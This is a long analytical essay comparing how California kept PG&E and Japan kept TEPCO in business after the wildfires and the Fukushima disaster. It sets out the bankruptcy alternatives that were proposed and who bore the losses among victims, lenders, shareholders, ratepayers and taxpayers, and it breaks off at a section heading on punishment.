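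Governor Newsom called the situation "unacceptable" and blamed neglect, according to KQED's *PG&E Rejects San Francisco's Offer to Buy the City's Electric Grid*. But the state kept allowing shutoffs, which PG&E's chief executive said might continue for ten years. Most households could evidently go without electricity for a few days if the alternative was another Camp Fire, but they needed crews to restore it safely. PG&E had switched off nearly 25,000 miles of line in the first shutoff, and people had to inspect it for damage before turning the power back on.

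Japan gave up a large share of its power plants for much longer. Nuclear reactors had supplied almost a third of the country's electricity, but by September 2013 nearly all of the remaining 50 were offline, as Reuters' *Japan ponders Fukushima options, but TEPCO too big to fail* reported. From later that month until August 2015, none ran. Power companies burned more imported fuel and customers used less electricity. Reuters estimated that restarting TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant alone would save about $1 billion a month in fuel. Japan managed to replace the reactors, at a high cost, but the government still kept the company that owned 17 of them. Without the reactors, the country also depended more on TEPCO's grid and its gas and oil plants.

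### The reasons for keeping TEPCO

The government's written statement of May 13, 2011 cited its "social responsibility" for having promoted nuclear power and promised to minimize the burden on the public, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco, state strike compensation deal* (2011). Officials, analysts and the company itself gave more practical reasons, which amount to an argument with four premises:

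1. Tokyo's electricity supply must continue.
2. Nobody else could take over the network or the clean-up in time.
3. If TEPCO failed, victims would get their money later, or get less of it.
4. A default would spread through the bond market.

Mana Nakazora, a credit analyst at BNP Paribas, told the news agency AFP that the government couldn't let TEPCO fail, mainly because it supplied electricity to around a third of the population. Paul Scalise of Temple University's Japan campus said the government wanted TEPCO solvent to avoid blackouts and soaring prices, GPS Daily reported. Tokyo did need the power, but an insolvent company can keep supplying it, as PG&E did through seventeen months of bankruptcy. TEPCO would have needed cash for fuel, which a court or the government could have arranged, as the banks did in March 2011.

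The clean-up is a better reason for keeping TEPCO. Even CNIC, which criticized the rescue, thought it "not unreasonable" for the government to keep the company while the accident was still going on, because liquidation might have hampered the work. The people who knew the damaged reactors worked for TEPCO and its contractors, and nobody could have trained replacements in a few weeks. But this is a reason to keep the workers at the plant, whoever owns the company, and it grew weaker as the emergency passed. In 2013, after TEPCO admitted that contaminated water had reached the Pacific, policymakers considered giving the clean-up to an agency like Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that dismantles old nuclear sites. The obstacles Reuters listed were a probable need for new legislation, the unknown cost to taxpayers, and the consequences for other utilities, none of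 which concerned whether another body could do the work.

TEPCO told Reuters that victims might not be "properly compensated" if it went bankrupt. This was true of an ordinary bankruptcy, because bondholders ranked ahead of victims. But the government could have made up the shortfall itself, as Morita and City Journal both proposed, and it provided the money anyway under its own scheme. Bankruptcy would have left victims short only if the state had refused to pay them except through TEPCO.

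In California, the fire victims needed a confirmed plan before they could be paid, but the bondholders' rival plan could have met that need without protecting the old shareholders.

The bond market argument would apply to any company that had borrowed as much as TEPCO, whether or not it supplied electricity. TEPCO was Japan's largest corporate bond issuer, with about 8 percent of a 62 trillion yen market. Domestic investors, including pension funds, held nearly all of its bonds, and Nakazora warned of possible effects on future pensions. PG&E's $18 billion of unsecured bonds were a tiny part of a multitrillion-dollar American market, so California had less reason to fear a default.

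TEPCO's bondholders were also better protected than the warnings suggested. They had priority over banks and victims, so they would have lost principal only if TEPCO's assets had sold for less than about a third of book value. Large permanent losses were therefore unlikely. A default could still have delayed their payments, and it was reasonable to fear that it would scare investors away from other power companies, which relied on bonds and needed more money for fuel. The banks had more to lose than the bondholders because their loans were unsecured.

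### Could TEPCO have followed Japan Airlines?

Many people in Japan asked why TEPCO couldn't fail as Japan Airlines (JAL) had. JAL filed for court reorganization on January 19, 2010, with liabilities of 2.32 trillion yen. The Japan Times called it the biggest non-financial corporate failure in Japan's postwar history. JAL's planes kept flying during the reorganization. Shareholders lost everything, lenders wrote off most of their unsecured loans, and a state-backed fund put in new capital. JAL returned to the stock exchange in 2012.

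Okumura (2012), in *A couple of reasons why the electricity has kept flowing*, a post to a forum on Japanese politics, pointed out that "legal bankruptcy" covers restructuring as well as liquidation. Okumura, a former industry ministry official, thought that TEPCO could have gone through a restructuring while the government supported victims much as it did in the end. With the details filled in from the JAL case, it might have worked like this:

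1. TEPCO files for reorganization, and the court stops creditors from seizing its assets while it goes on supplying power.
2. The government funds compensation separately, so that victims don't have to wait for the case to end.
3. A court-approved plan reduces what TEPCO owes to banks and other creditors, and cancels or dilutes the old shares.
4. The reorganized company repays the government out of its future earnings.

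This route was attractive because creditors would have borne part of the loss. TEPCO owed 3.4 trillion yen in bank loans, and halving them would have saved 1.7 trillion yen, more than a third of the first compensation estimate.

Okumura also gave reasons for caution about bankruptcy. Large losses at the banks could have set off another financial crisis while Japan's economy was recovering from the earthquake and still feeling the effects of the 2008 crisis. Bankruptcy would also have made a lawsuit over the natural disaster exception more likely. Banks and victims would have competed for the same money, so the banks would have gained if a court had ruled that the exception applied and TEPCO owed the victims nothing. Under the government's scheme, the banks expected full repayment and had no reason to bring such a case.

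TEPCO and Japan Airlines (JAL) differed in other ways too. JAL's passengers could fly with its rival, All Nippon Airways, if JAL stopped flying. TEPCO's liabilities were around 13 trillion yen before any compensation, more than five times JAL's, and nobody knew how large the compensation would be. A reorganization divides a company's value among its creditors, which is hard to do while one group's claims are still growing. PG&E's fires, by contrast, were out by the time its plan fixed a total for victims and left a trust to divide it.

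These objections were persuasive in the spring of 2011 but much less so by July 2012, when the state put 1 trillion yen into TEPCO. By then officials had an estimate of the compensation and a law to fund it, and the worst of the emergency was over. The government could have made its money conditional on a court reorganization. In 2013 Taro Kono, a member of parliament for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, still said that taxpayers should not put money in "without TEPCO going down", but he told Reuters that almost nobody else was pressing for liquidation.

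Kubo (久保), in *原子力事業者の法的整理*, reports that TEPCO itself looked into filing for reorganization after the accident. Law professors and a practising lawyer later drafted plans for putting a nuclear operator through court insolvency proceedings. Two official panels discussed the idea, according to Kubo (2017) in *原子力事業者に関わる新たな論点*.

In *A Cash-out Scheme for TEPCO's Reparation*, the economists Hosoe and Tanaka proposed keeping a smaller TEPCO. They found that the company had few assets it could quickly turn into cash, so it would have to sell either its power plants or its wires to pay several trillion yen of compensation. It could survive as a grid company or as a generating company, with the nuclear business split off. Finding buyers would have been difficult, because the government had not yet decided on the future of nuclear power or on how to open up the electricity market. But the businesses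 could be separated, and in 2016 TEPCO moved its grid, its fuel and thermal power business and its retail sales into separate companies, though it kept ownership of all three.

### Four ways to replace PG&E's owners

The California governor's office said in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 350* (2020) that it wanted PG&E to leave bankruptcy able to make "massive upgrades" to its system and to compensate victims swiftly. A company with different owners could have done both, and Californians proposed several such companies.

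#### San Francisco's offer for the local grid

San Francisco offered $2.5 billion in September 2019 for PG&E's wires in the city. Bill Johnson, PG&E's chief executive, replied that the price was too low, that customers' rates would rise, and that the facilities were "not for sale". He added that PG&E didn't need to sell any businesses to leave bankruptcy and would have a duty to get the best price if it ever considered such a sale, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E Rejects San Francisco's $2.5 Billion Bid to Buy Assets* (2019). Johnson doubted that anyone else would serve the city better, but Sacramento and Palo Alto have run their own electric utilities for decades.

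In 2021 San Francisco asked the CPUC to set a fair price for PG&E's assets in the city, which should have taken 18 months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco lawmakers announce plan to 'break up' with PG&E* (2026). Five years later the commission was still working on it. State senator Scott Wiener blamed hundreds of filings by PG&E, which denied the claim. His bill to speed up such cases stalled in April 2026 after PG&E and its union opposed it, according to Davis Vanguard's *Senate Energy Committee Blocks PG&E Breakup Bill* (2026). The city finished its environmental review that July and said the project could move on to the valuation, according to KALW's *San Francisco moving closer to buying PG&E assets in the city* (2026).

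In October 2026 PG&E told the CPUC that a takeover would cost $22.5 billion, while the city estimated $3.4 billion. RTTNews' *PG&E Estimates San Francisco Grid Takeover Cost At $22.5 Bln* (2026) divides PG&E's figure into $13.9 billion for the property and $8.6 billion for business losses and for separating the city's grid. According to World Journal's *開價高6倍 PG&E估出售電網要225億挨批荒謬*, the city's utility says San Francisco accounts for about 5 percent of PG&E's demand and values PG&E's whole system at about $60 billion. PG&E's price for the property would be 23 percent of that $60 billion. San Francisco's share of the system's value could exceed its share of demand, since underground lines in a dense city cost a lot to build, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference.

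PG&E's claim about separation costs is stronger. The company says it would have to build a replacement substation and reroute lines to keep supplying customers outside the city. San Francisco also has little wildfire risk, so its departure could leave fewer customers to pay for the dangerous rural lines. Changing the owner of the whole company would avoid both problems.

#### A customer-owned cooperative

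In November 2019, San José mayor Sam Liccardo and 21 other mayors asked the CPUC and the governor to turn PG&E into a cooperative owned by its customers. They described the investors then competing for the company as "Wall Street titans" interested in short-term gain, KQED reported. By December the coalition had 114 elected leaders from areas with over 8 million people, more than half of those PG&E served, according to YubaNet (2019).

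The cooperative would have sold bonds to buy out shareholders and repaid the bonds through customers' bills. Liccardo didn't know what this would cost, though ABC7 News' *22 mayors, including San Jose's, pushing to make PG&E customer owned* mentioned one estimate of $50 billion. Customers could still save money, because lenders usually accept a lower return than shareholders. If PG&E had $10 billion of shareholders' money in its network and the regulator allowed a 10 percent profit on it, customers would pay $1 billion a year for that, before tax. If the cooperative replaced that money with bonds at 5 percent, they would pay $500 million in interest. But a cooperative has no outside shareholders to absorb the cost of a fire that its managers could have prevented, so its customers would have to pay.

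The coalition had a letter and a set of principles, but it lacked investors like those behind the two plans before the bankruptcy court. More than 200 local officials still opposed PG&E's plan when the CPUC approved it in May 2020, warning of a "junk bond" company with nearly $40 billion of debt, according to Bloomberg's *PG&E Wins California Approval of Bankruptcy Plan*. PG&E answered that it would issue investment-grade bonds. The coalition's own proposal might have required more borrowing, which made its complaint about debt awkward. A detailed plan for a cooperative might have addressed this problem, but nobody could have produced and financed one in the month left before the June 30 deadline.

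#### The governor's sale process

Governor Newsom's agreement with PG&E in March 2020 provided for a sale of the whole company. He had rejected PG&E's plan in December and a revised version a month later (Thompson and Nguyen, 2020, *PG&E reaches bankruptcy deal with California governor*). Jared Ellias, a law professor, told FOX 11 that PG&E's promise to sell itself to the state or another buyer made the settlement unique.

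Under the U.S. Bankruptcy Court's *Amended Order Pursuant to 11 U.S.C. §§ 105 and 363* (2020), if the judge had not confirmed a plan by June 30, PG&E would have had ten business days to appoint a chief transition officer to oversee its safety work. Bidders, including the state or a buyer it supported, could then have offered to buy nearly all of PG&E's assets or to take over its shares through a new plan. Any sale would have had to close by September 30, 2021. The transition officer would have reported to PG&E's chief executive and had no power to sell the business, so the existing staff would have run the network in the meantime.

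The governor's office, PG&E and the court therefore all accepted that PG&E could get a new owner within fifteen months without an interruption in service. They never tested this, because Judge Montali confirmed PG&E's plan on June 20. The June deadline also limited the governor. His lawyers told the court in March that delaying the creditors' vote to improve the plan might normally be prudent, but that they were aware of the deadline (S&P Global, 2020).

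#### Golden State Energy

On June 30, 2020, Newsom signed another backup measure, SB 350, which allows the governor to set up a nonprofit company, Golden State Energy, to take over PG&E. *The Golden State Energy Act* (California Legislature, 2020) permits a forced purchase only if the CPUC decides that PG&E should lose its operating licence. Golden State Energy could take possession as soon as it deposited the court's estimate of fair compensation. The CPUC can also ask a court to appoint a receiver, who would run the network without owning it.

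Under SB 350, Golden State Energy would replace PG&E and its shareholders and take over the network. To skip the usual approval for buying a utility, it would have to accept PG&E's union contracts and pension obligations. The CPUC would still regulate the utility. The legislature evidently thought California could replace the company while keeping the service, the network and the staff.

Hardly anyone wanted to use the law. State senator Jerry Hill, who wrote it, said he hoped the state would never need it, because using it would mean PG&E had failed again, Utility Dive reported. *Just the Facts SB 350 Hill Golden State Energy Act* (2020), from IBEW 1245, the union for PG&E's workers, called never needing the law the union's "most urgent desire". PG&E and San Francisco are far from agreeing on the value of that one city's wires, so the price of the whole company could also be a problem. A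 new owner would still have PG&E's old lines running through dry hills. Golden State Energy could join the Wildfire Fund, but its customers would bear more of the remaining risk, and the act lets it charge them even for its fines, which other utilities can't do. The CPUC has not revoked PG&E's licence, so the state has never used the law.

### Lenders, political ties and the public accounts

Japan's need for electricity doesn't explain why it kept TEPCO out of bankruptcy court, so other motives probably mattered. One was protecting lenders, which is hard to separate from the fear of a financial crisis because the rescue served both purposes. But the government gave way when the banks refused to forgive any of their older loans. It seems to have protected lenders more than market stability required, or at least it never found out how large a loss they could have absorbed.

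Political ties are a weaker explanation for Japan. TEPCO had been close to its regulators, and those relationships probably had some influence on the rescue. However, the Democratic Party of Japan governed both when JAL failed and when TEPCO was rescued. The Japan Times reported that the party had apparently sent JAL to court partly to show a break with its predecessors' opaque deals with banks. When the Liberal Democratic Party returned to power in late 2012, it kept TEPCO alive too. In California, PG&E's influence shows more clearly in the bills that failed. Wiener's 2020 proposal to turn the company into a statewide public utility never got a hearing.

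A government's wish to avoid paying the costs itself explains more. Okumura quotes a magazine report that Eijiro Katsu, the top official at Japan's Finance Ministry, told politicians to avoid both a cap on TEPCO's liability and a legal bankruptcy, because he feared that either would leave the government to pay the compensation. The account is second-hand, though Okumura thought it fitted other press reports, and politicians later made the same argument openly. Taku Yamamoto, who headed the Liberal Democratic Party's energy panel, told Reuters that TEPCO was "in reality, bankrupt", but that if it went through a bankruptcy, the government would have to take over the clean-up and the compensation, using an unknown amount of tax money.

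Sadamatsu (定松), in *東京電力改革・1F問題委員会の分析*, compares the TEPCO scheme to the Japanese state's earlier financial support for Chisso, the chemical company whose mercury waste caused Minamata disease. That support was meant to let Chisso keep paying its victims. Because Chisso didn't supply electricity, its survival is good evidence that the state sometimes preserves a company because it owes compensation, so that the debt doesn't become the government's.

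California had a similar concern. SB 350 provides that the bonds for buying PG&E would not be state debt, and that only Golden State Energy would have to repay them.

### Hawaiian Electric after the Maui fire

Hawaiian Electric's case suggests that the need for electricity isn't enough to guarantee a utility a rescue. The company supplies about 95 percent of Hawaii's residents, and because each island has its own separate grid, no neighbouring utility could step in. On August 8, 2023, a wildfire destroyed much of the town of Lahaina on Maui and killed 102 people. Investigators traced the fire to the company's broken power lines. The share price fell by well over half within weeks, so investors evidently weren't counting on a rescue. A year later, the company warned that it might not be able to stay in business.

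Hawaiian Electric survived without a bankruptcy or a state takeover, mainly because other defendants paid part of the settlement. In 2024 the company, the state, Maui County, a large landowner and several other defendants agreed to settle for about $4 billion. Hawaiian Electric owed about half, payable over several years. It suspended its dividend, sold new shares, and sold most of a bank it owned. PG&E's fire settlements were more than ten times what Hawaiian Electric owed, and PG&E had nobody comparable to split them with.

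Hawaii also has a customer-owned utility of the kind Liccardo wanted. Kauai is the one large island with a separate electric company, which a cooperative bought from its corporate owner in 2002. The cooperative had no disaster claims to settle and, unlike San Francisco, had a willing seller.

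## Who bore the losses

The fires and the reactor accident cost far more than PG&E or TEPCO could pay, so keeping the companies in business meant deciding who else would pay. California's fire victims settled for a fixed sum and had to absorb any losses it didn't cover. Japan did not cap TEPCO's liability and is spreading the cost over decades among other power companies, electricity customers and taxpayers.

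### Fire victims in California

PG&E promised individual fire victims $13.5 billion, half of it in shares, probably because it would have struggled to pay the full amount in cash. In 2020 it was already selling $9 billion of new shares and borrowing heavily. To raise another $6.75 billion, it would have had to sell 75 percent more stock or take on more debt, and the CPUC had already waived the company's normal debt limit. Giving shares directly to the Fire Victim Trust meant PG&E didn't need to find buyers for them. New shares would have diluted existing shareholders' stake whether they were sold or given to the trust, but giving them to the trust left the victims with the risk that the price would fall. PG&E gave large investors fees and shares for supporting its stock sale, but it paid the victims no such fee.

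The trust received about 477 million shares, according to the Fire Victim Trust (2024), so it had to sell them at an average of about $14.15 each to raise the promised $6.75 billion. At $10 a share, the stake would have been worth about $4.8 billion, and the whole settlement $11.5 billion instead of $13.5 billion.

The trust sold its shares in batches and announced the sale of the last 67.7 million in December 2023. It reported proceeds of $1.2 billion from its final sales. If all of that came from the December batch, those shares sold for about $17.70 each. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the trust's assets eventually came to just over $14 billion, slightly more than the settlement's nominal value.

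Victims still received much less than they were awarded. The Fire Victim Trust (2026) reports that it had awarded $19.57 billion and paid $13.96 billion by October 31, 2026. Its final distribution, on October 14, brought payments to 71.25 percent of each approved claim, and the remaining $5.6 billion will go unpaid.

The shares explain little of that shortfall, because the $13.5 billion itself was too small. Even if PG&E had paid it all in cash, it would have covered only 69 percent of the awards. For the victims to be paid in full, the shares would have had to sell for about $27 each. Some victims' lawyers had led their clients to expect more. The trustee, Cathy Yanni, said that "in bankruptcy, no one gets 100%", but PG&E's ordinary suppliers did, because the plan left their claims intact.

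The shares contributed to the delay. The trust could not know how much selling the shares would raise or how much the claims would total, and paying the first claimants too much would have left too little for later ones. It therefore paid everyone the same percentage of their claim and raised that percentage over time.

| When the increase took effect | Share of each approved claim paid so far |
|---|---|
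| March 2021 | 30% |
| February 2022 | 45% |
| Early 2023 | 60% |
| April 2024 | 66% |
| October 2024 | 70% |
| October 2026 | 71.25% |

Payments to fire victims started slowly. More than 71,000 people had filed claims by the February 2021 deadline, according to United Policyholders' *Fire Victim Trust to Begin Making First Pro Rata Payments* (2021). By mid-April, only 183 payments had gone out at the 30 percent rate, Insurance Journal (2021) reported. Another 7,364 preliminary payments averaged about $13,000 each, which would have covered only a small part of the cost of rebuilding a house.

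The last increase came from the Fire Victim Trust's lawsuit settlement with Davey Tree, a tree-trimming contractor. According to its notices, the trust had also settled with PG&E's directors and officers and with the consulting firm McKinsey. Some of the victims' money therefore came from people and firms that had worked for PG&E.

Insurers settled for $11 billion in cash, or about 65 percent of their claims, based on the early figure of about $17 billion in PG&E's bankruptcy announcement. This was a smaller share than the victims received, but insurers were paid much sooner. For a victim who received every payment on the earliest possible date, the payments were worth about 65 percent of the claim in July 2020, discounted at 5 percent a year. Most victims waited longer, so their payments were worth less. Insurers could also spread their loss over many policies, while many households in Paradise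 had lost most of what they owned.

### Victims in Fukushima

The Japanese state funds whatever compensation TEPCO owes, so victims don't receive just a percentage of their claims. By March 2026, TEPCO had paid 11.68 trillion yen, about two and a half times the first official estimate of 4.5 trillion. Japan's Board of Audit, which checks the government's accounts, gave this figure in its November 2026 report on the rescue. 日本時事新聞's *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度 株価が今のままなら15年延びる 検査院* (2026) covers the findings in detail.

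About 7.94 trillion yen of that went to evacuees, businesses and other victims. The other 3.74 trillion reimbursed public bodies for decontamination, mostly soil removal, and for storing the waste. By TEPCO's count, individuals had received about 4 trillion yen by the end of May 2026, roughly a third of the total.

Full compensation covers only losses that TEPCO accepts or a court recognizes. A government panel issues guidelines on what counts, and in December 2022, after victims had won group lawsuits, it widened the payments for mental suffering. TEPCO estimated that it owed about 1.48 million people another 385 billion yen, which the guidelines had left out for more than a decade. It had paid about 1.37 million of them by March 2026, but it could not send claim forms to about 60,000, most of whom it could no longer trace.

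Japan began releasing treated water from the Fukushima Daiichi plant into the sea in August 2023, and some countries restricted imports of Japanese seafood. In 12 cases, TEPCO subtracted a total of 433 million yen from compensation because the claimants had received government subsidies to find new markets. The industry ministry had told TEPCO that the subsidies were not meant to cover losses. TEPCO eventually agreed that the deductions were unnecessary and withdrew them.

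Comparing California's 71.25 percent with Japan's 100 percent is misleading because the trust measured its payments against its own awards, while TEPCO pays in full on a definition of damage that has already proved too narrow. Even so, TEPCO's victims could get more once the panel corrected the guidelines, because the total was not fixed, whereas PG&E's victims could not seek more from the company when the awards passed $13.5 billion.

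### Bondholders and banks

Lenders did better than victims in California and lost no principal in Japan.

PG&E's bondholders and the fire victims were both unsecured creditors. The company refinanced $11.85 billion of the debt it owed bondholders at lower interest rates, which it expected to save customers about $700 million in present value. Lenders gave up roughly that amount in future interest, or about 6 percent of the refinanced debt, while the fire victims lost nearly 29 percent of their awards.

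TEPCO had to repay about 549 billion yen of bonds in the fiscal year starting in April 2011 and 748 billion in the next, according to a review of its finances that the Cabinet Secretariat (2011) published in October 2011. The total of about 1.3 trillion yen was more than the 1 trillion that the state put into the company in July 2012. Without the state's capital, TEPCO would have struggled to repay bondholders and buy fuel at the same time, although the capital didn't go directly to bondholders.

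The same review calculated TEPCO's adjusted net assets at 1.29 trillion yen, assuming that state grants would cover all the compensation. If TEPCO had paid the estimated 4.5 trillion yen itself, its net assets would have been about minus 3.2 trillion. The grants therefore protected lenders as well as victims. If TEPCO had been liquidated at half of book value, banks would have recovered about 20 percent of their loans and lost roughly 2.7 trillion yen.

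Seventy-seven banks kept refinancing their loans to TEPCO, as the company said in its 2014 business plan, and continued to earn interest. Some might have preferred to stop lending to such a weak company.

### Shareholders

The existing shareholders of both companies kept a stake, although shareholders rank last in a bankruptcy. PG&E's shareholders kept theirs even though the fire victims ended up $5.6 billion short, because the victims had agreed to a fixed settlement before anyone knew how much their claims would total.

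TEPCO's private shareholders lost half their voting power and their dividends. They still hold about 1.6 billion shares, which were worth nearly 1 trillion yen at the average fiscal 2025 price of 614.9 yen. In a reorganization like that of Japan Airlines, they would have lost all of it. Many of today's shareholders bought their shares after the accident, so the current price doesn't measure what the original investors lost. People who owned shares in March 2011 and sold soon afterwards lost the most.

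### How Japan divides the cost of Fukushima

The Japanese government estimates that the Fukushima accident will cost 23.4 trillion yen and expects TEPCO to bear about 17 trillion, according to The Japan News' *Tepco's Rebuilding Still Far from Complete* (2026). In December 2023 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry expected to pass 15.4 trillion yen of the total to TEPCO through the Facilitation Corporation, leaving 8 trillion for dismantling the reactors.

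| Cost | Estimate (trillion yen) | Planned source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for victims | 9.2 | Contributions from TEPCO and other nuclear operators |
| Decontamination | 4.0 | Profit on the state's TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | 2.2 | The government's energy budget |
| Dismantling the reactors | 8.0 | TEPCO |
| Total | 23.4 | |

TEPCO's 17 trillion yen seems to include the profit on the state's shares. The Board of Audit calculated that if everything goes to plan, TEPCO will pay about 5.1 trillion yen in contributions. Adding 8 trillion for the reactors gives 13.1 trillion, and the total reaches 17.1 trillion only if the 4 trillion from selling the shares is included.

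Counting that 4 trillion yen as TEPCO's money is odd, because the state put up the capital and took the risk, and so would normally keep any profit. In the government's defence, the profit depends on TEPCO's earnings, and the state's shares reduce the portion of those earnings that private shareholders can expect. But if the shares sell for less than planned, the government has to cover the shortfall in decontamination funding from another source.

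The total may also be too low. In October 2011 the official review estimated that dismantling the four worst-hit reactor units would cost 1.15 trillion yen, about a seventh of today's estimate. Full removal of the melted fuel, the hardest part, has not started. The Board of Audit now puts the cost at at least 5.8 trillion yen, and *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that it could far exceed current plans.

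### What the state's shares would have to sell for

In 2016 the government decided it would need a profit of 4 trillion yen from its TEPCO shares to cover decontamination. According to the Board of Audit, this would require an average sale price of 1,500 yen per share. At the fiscal 2025 average share price of 614.9 yen, the profit would be only 1.05 trillion yen. The Facilitation Corporation has not sold any shares yet.

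The two results show how many shares the Board had in mind. The profit is

profit = number of shares × sale price − purchase cost

If the share price falls from 1,500 yen to 614.9, a drop of 885.1 yen, the Corporation's profit from selling its shares falls by 2.95 trillion yen, which implies about 3.33 billion shares. At 1,500 yen each, they would sell for 5 trillion yen, leaving a profit of 4 trillion after subtracting the 1 trillion the Corporation paid in 2012.

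By the Board's figures, the Corporation paid the equivalent of 300 yen per share, which makes sense if its preferred shares now convert at that price. Under the 2012 terms, they would have converted into about 5 billion ordinary shares, at 200 yen each.

| Average sale price | Sale proceeds (trillion yen) | Profit (trillion yen) | Shortfall against 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 yen | 5.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
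| 1,000 yen | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 614.9 yen | 2.05 | 1.05 | 2.95 |
| 300 yen | 1.0 | 0 | 4.0 |

The state has roughly doubled its money on paper, but it needs a share price of 1,500 yen, almost two and a half times the current one. After conversion, TEPCO would have about 4.9 billion shares, worth 7.4 trillion yen at that price. If investors paid ten times annual profit, TEPCO would need to earn about 740 billion yen a year to reach that value. It expected to lose 641 billion yen in fiscal 2025, mostly because of a charge for dismantling the reactors. Selling the state's 3.33 billion shares could also push the price down, since that is twice as many as private investors now hold.

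The government's plan to sell its TEPCO shares at a high price also conflicts with its plan to collect contributions from the company, since the more it collects, the less it can expect from the sale. A contribution of 100 billion yen a year reduces pre-tax profit by about 20 yen per share. If the shares sold at ten times profit, that would lower their price by about 200 yen and the state's gain by nearly 700 billion yen.

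### Other utilities

Japan's other nuclear operators, including the owner of the Onagawa plant, will pay for much of the compensation. Since fiscal 2021 the operators' general contributions have totalled 194.6 billion yen a year, of which TEPCO pays 67.5 billion and the others 127.1 billion. If the government's plan works, the others will pay about 4 trillion of the 9.2 trillion yen in victims' compensation, or 44 percent. In 2011 the government simulated a similar share, 48 percent, but a smaller amount, 2.4 trillion yen.

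TEPCO's special contribution averaged 61.1 billion yen a year up to fiscal 2021. The Facilitation Corporation asked for nothing in fiscal 2022, when high fuel prices pushed TEPCO into a loss. Over the next three years it asked for 230 billion, 70 billion and 40 billion yen. The Board of Audit told the Corporation to explain its reasons when it doesn't ask for a special contribution.

The size of that contribution affects how long everyone else has to pay. The Board calculated when the state would recover its 15.4 trillion yen under four sets of assumptions. The last column below adds a rough estimate of the cost to the other operators, assuming they keep paying 127.1 billion yen for each extra year.

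| Assumptions | Recovery ends (fiscal year) | TEPCO's total contributions (trillion yen) | Extra cost to other operators (trillion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share profit and special contribution both meet their targets | 2050 | 5.14 | 0 |
| Special contribution stays at 40 billion yen a year | 2054 | 4.53 | 0.5 |
| Share price stays at 614.9 yen | 2059 | 6.58 | 1.1 |
| Both stay at current levels | 2065 | 5.63 | 1.9 |

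In the target case, TEPCO's special contribution is 50 billion yen a year until fiscal 2032 and 100 billion yen a year after that. If the share price is below target and the other targets are met, TEPCO pays 1.4 trillion yen more than planned. This covers about half of the profit shortfall, and the other operators cover more than a third.

TEPCO fares better if its special contribution also stays at 40 billion yen. It then pays 0.5 trillion yen more than planned, while the other operators pay 1.9 trillion yen more. A low special contribution shifts costs from TEPCO to the other companies, because they have to keep paying until the state has its money back. The Board therefore has good reason to want an explanation when the Corporation asks TEPCO for no special contribution.

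California's other utilities paid nothing toward PG&E's 2015 to 2018 fires. Through the Wildfire Fund, a utility with few fires may subsidize one with many, but it gets protection in return.

### Taxpayers and the interest bill

Even if the Japanese government recovers all 15.4 trillion yen, taxpayers will have paid the interest. The government funds the grants by borrowing from financial institutions for a year at a time, and it owed about 7.92 trillion yen in fiscal 2025. The general budget covers the interest, and power companies' contributions don't repay it.

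This cost the state very little while interest rates were near zero. From fiscal 2011 to 2025, it paid 50.8 billion yen in interest. The Bank of Japan ended its negative interest rates in March 2024, and by March 2026 the average rate on these loans had reached 1.287 percent. At that rate, the interest comes to about 102 billion yen a year, twice the total for the previous fifteen years. The government added 71.5 billion yen to its interest fund in April 2026, but the Board expects the fund to run out by June 2027.

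Interest would total about 1.3 trillion yen if the debt fell evenly to zero by fiscal 2050 and the rate stayed the same, or about 2 trillion if recovery took until 2065. Both figures are probably too low, because TEPCO can still draw nearly 4 trillion yen in grants and rates may rise further. It was reasonable to describe the aid as an advance that the state would get back in 2011, when borrowing cost almost nothing, but that description has become steadily less accurate.

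Japanese taxpayers also pay for storing the contaminated soil. In principle, they also pay for decontaminating the areas closest to the plant, a cost the ministry leaves out of the 15.4 trillion yen. They would bear the loss if the shares fell below 300 yen.

In California, taxpayers lost money less directly. Companies can generally deduct compensation payments from their taxable income, so at the 21 percent federal rate, PG&E saves $21 in tax for every $100 of deductible fire costs, once it has enough profit to use the deduction. Cities, counties and other public bodies also accepted $1 billion in cash to settle claims for their own losses.

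### Ratepayers

PG&E's customers didn't pay directly for the destruction of Paradise, but their bills include a charge to repay $7.5 billion of the company's bonds. PG&E is meant to cancel that charge with credits, and customers would bear some of the cost if the credits fell short. Customers also helped keep PG&E in business by paying into the Wildfire Fund, which the company needed in order to leave bankruptcy.

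TEPCO's customers paid sooner, through an 8.46 percent increase in regulated prices that the government approved in 2012, mostly to cover costs such as the extra fuel TEPCO burned while its reactors were off. Nuclear operators elsewhere in Japan can also try to recover their contributions through their prices, so households that never bought electricity from TEPCO may be paying for its accident. Competition limits how much any supplier can add to bills, and suppliers cover the rest from their profits.

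TEPCO now hopes to get more of the money from new customers. It needs about 500 billion yen a year for compensation and the clean-up, and plans to earn it partly by selling power to data centres, possibly at a surcharge, as SBS's *일본 도쿄전력, AI 인프라에 9년간 86조 원 투자…데이터센터 유치* reported in November 2026. Restarting one reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa adds about 100 billion yen a year to its earnings, so covering the 500 billion would take five restarts. TEPCO conceded in its latest business plan that restarts alone would not fix its finances.

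| Group | PG&E | TEPCO |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Received 71.25% of their awards between 2021 and 2026 | Receive full payment for recognized losses, though the guidelines left some out for years |
| Insurers | Settled for $11 billion in cash, about 65% of an early count of claims | Had little exposure, because private nuclear cover excluded earthquakes and tsunamis |
| Bondholders and banks | Gave up some future interest | Wrote off nothing, but banks had to keep lending |
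| Old shareholders | Kept a diluted stake and lost dividends for a time | Kept their shares but lost half their votes, and dividends stopped |
| Ratepayers | Help fund the Wildfire Fund, and bear the risk that bond credits fall short | Paid higher prices from 2012, and may pay for contributions through their bills |
| Taxpayers | Lose tax revenue when PG&E deducts fire costs | Pay the interest and soil storage, and bear the risk on the shares |
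| Other utilities | Paid nothing for the 2015–2018 fires, but share the cost of later ones | Will pay about 4 trillion yen if targets are met, and more if they are not |

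## Punishment and control of a company that must keep running

A state that keeps a company in business can still punish it, punish its managers, or make some of their decisions for them. A fine on the company comes out of shareholders' money and leaves the managers in their jobs. A prison sentence or a dismissal punishes the managers and costs shareholders very little. An order to hire more inspectors or to leave a reactor off changes what the company does, though it may not punish anyone. Prosecutors in California won two criminal cases against PG&E and charged none of its executives. In Japan, three TEPCO executives stood trial, but nobody prosecuted the company.

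### What two convictions cost PG&E

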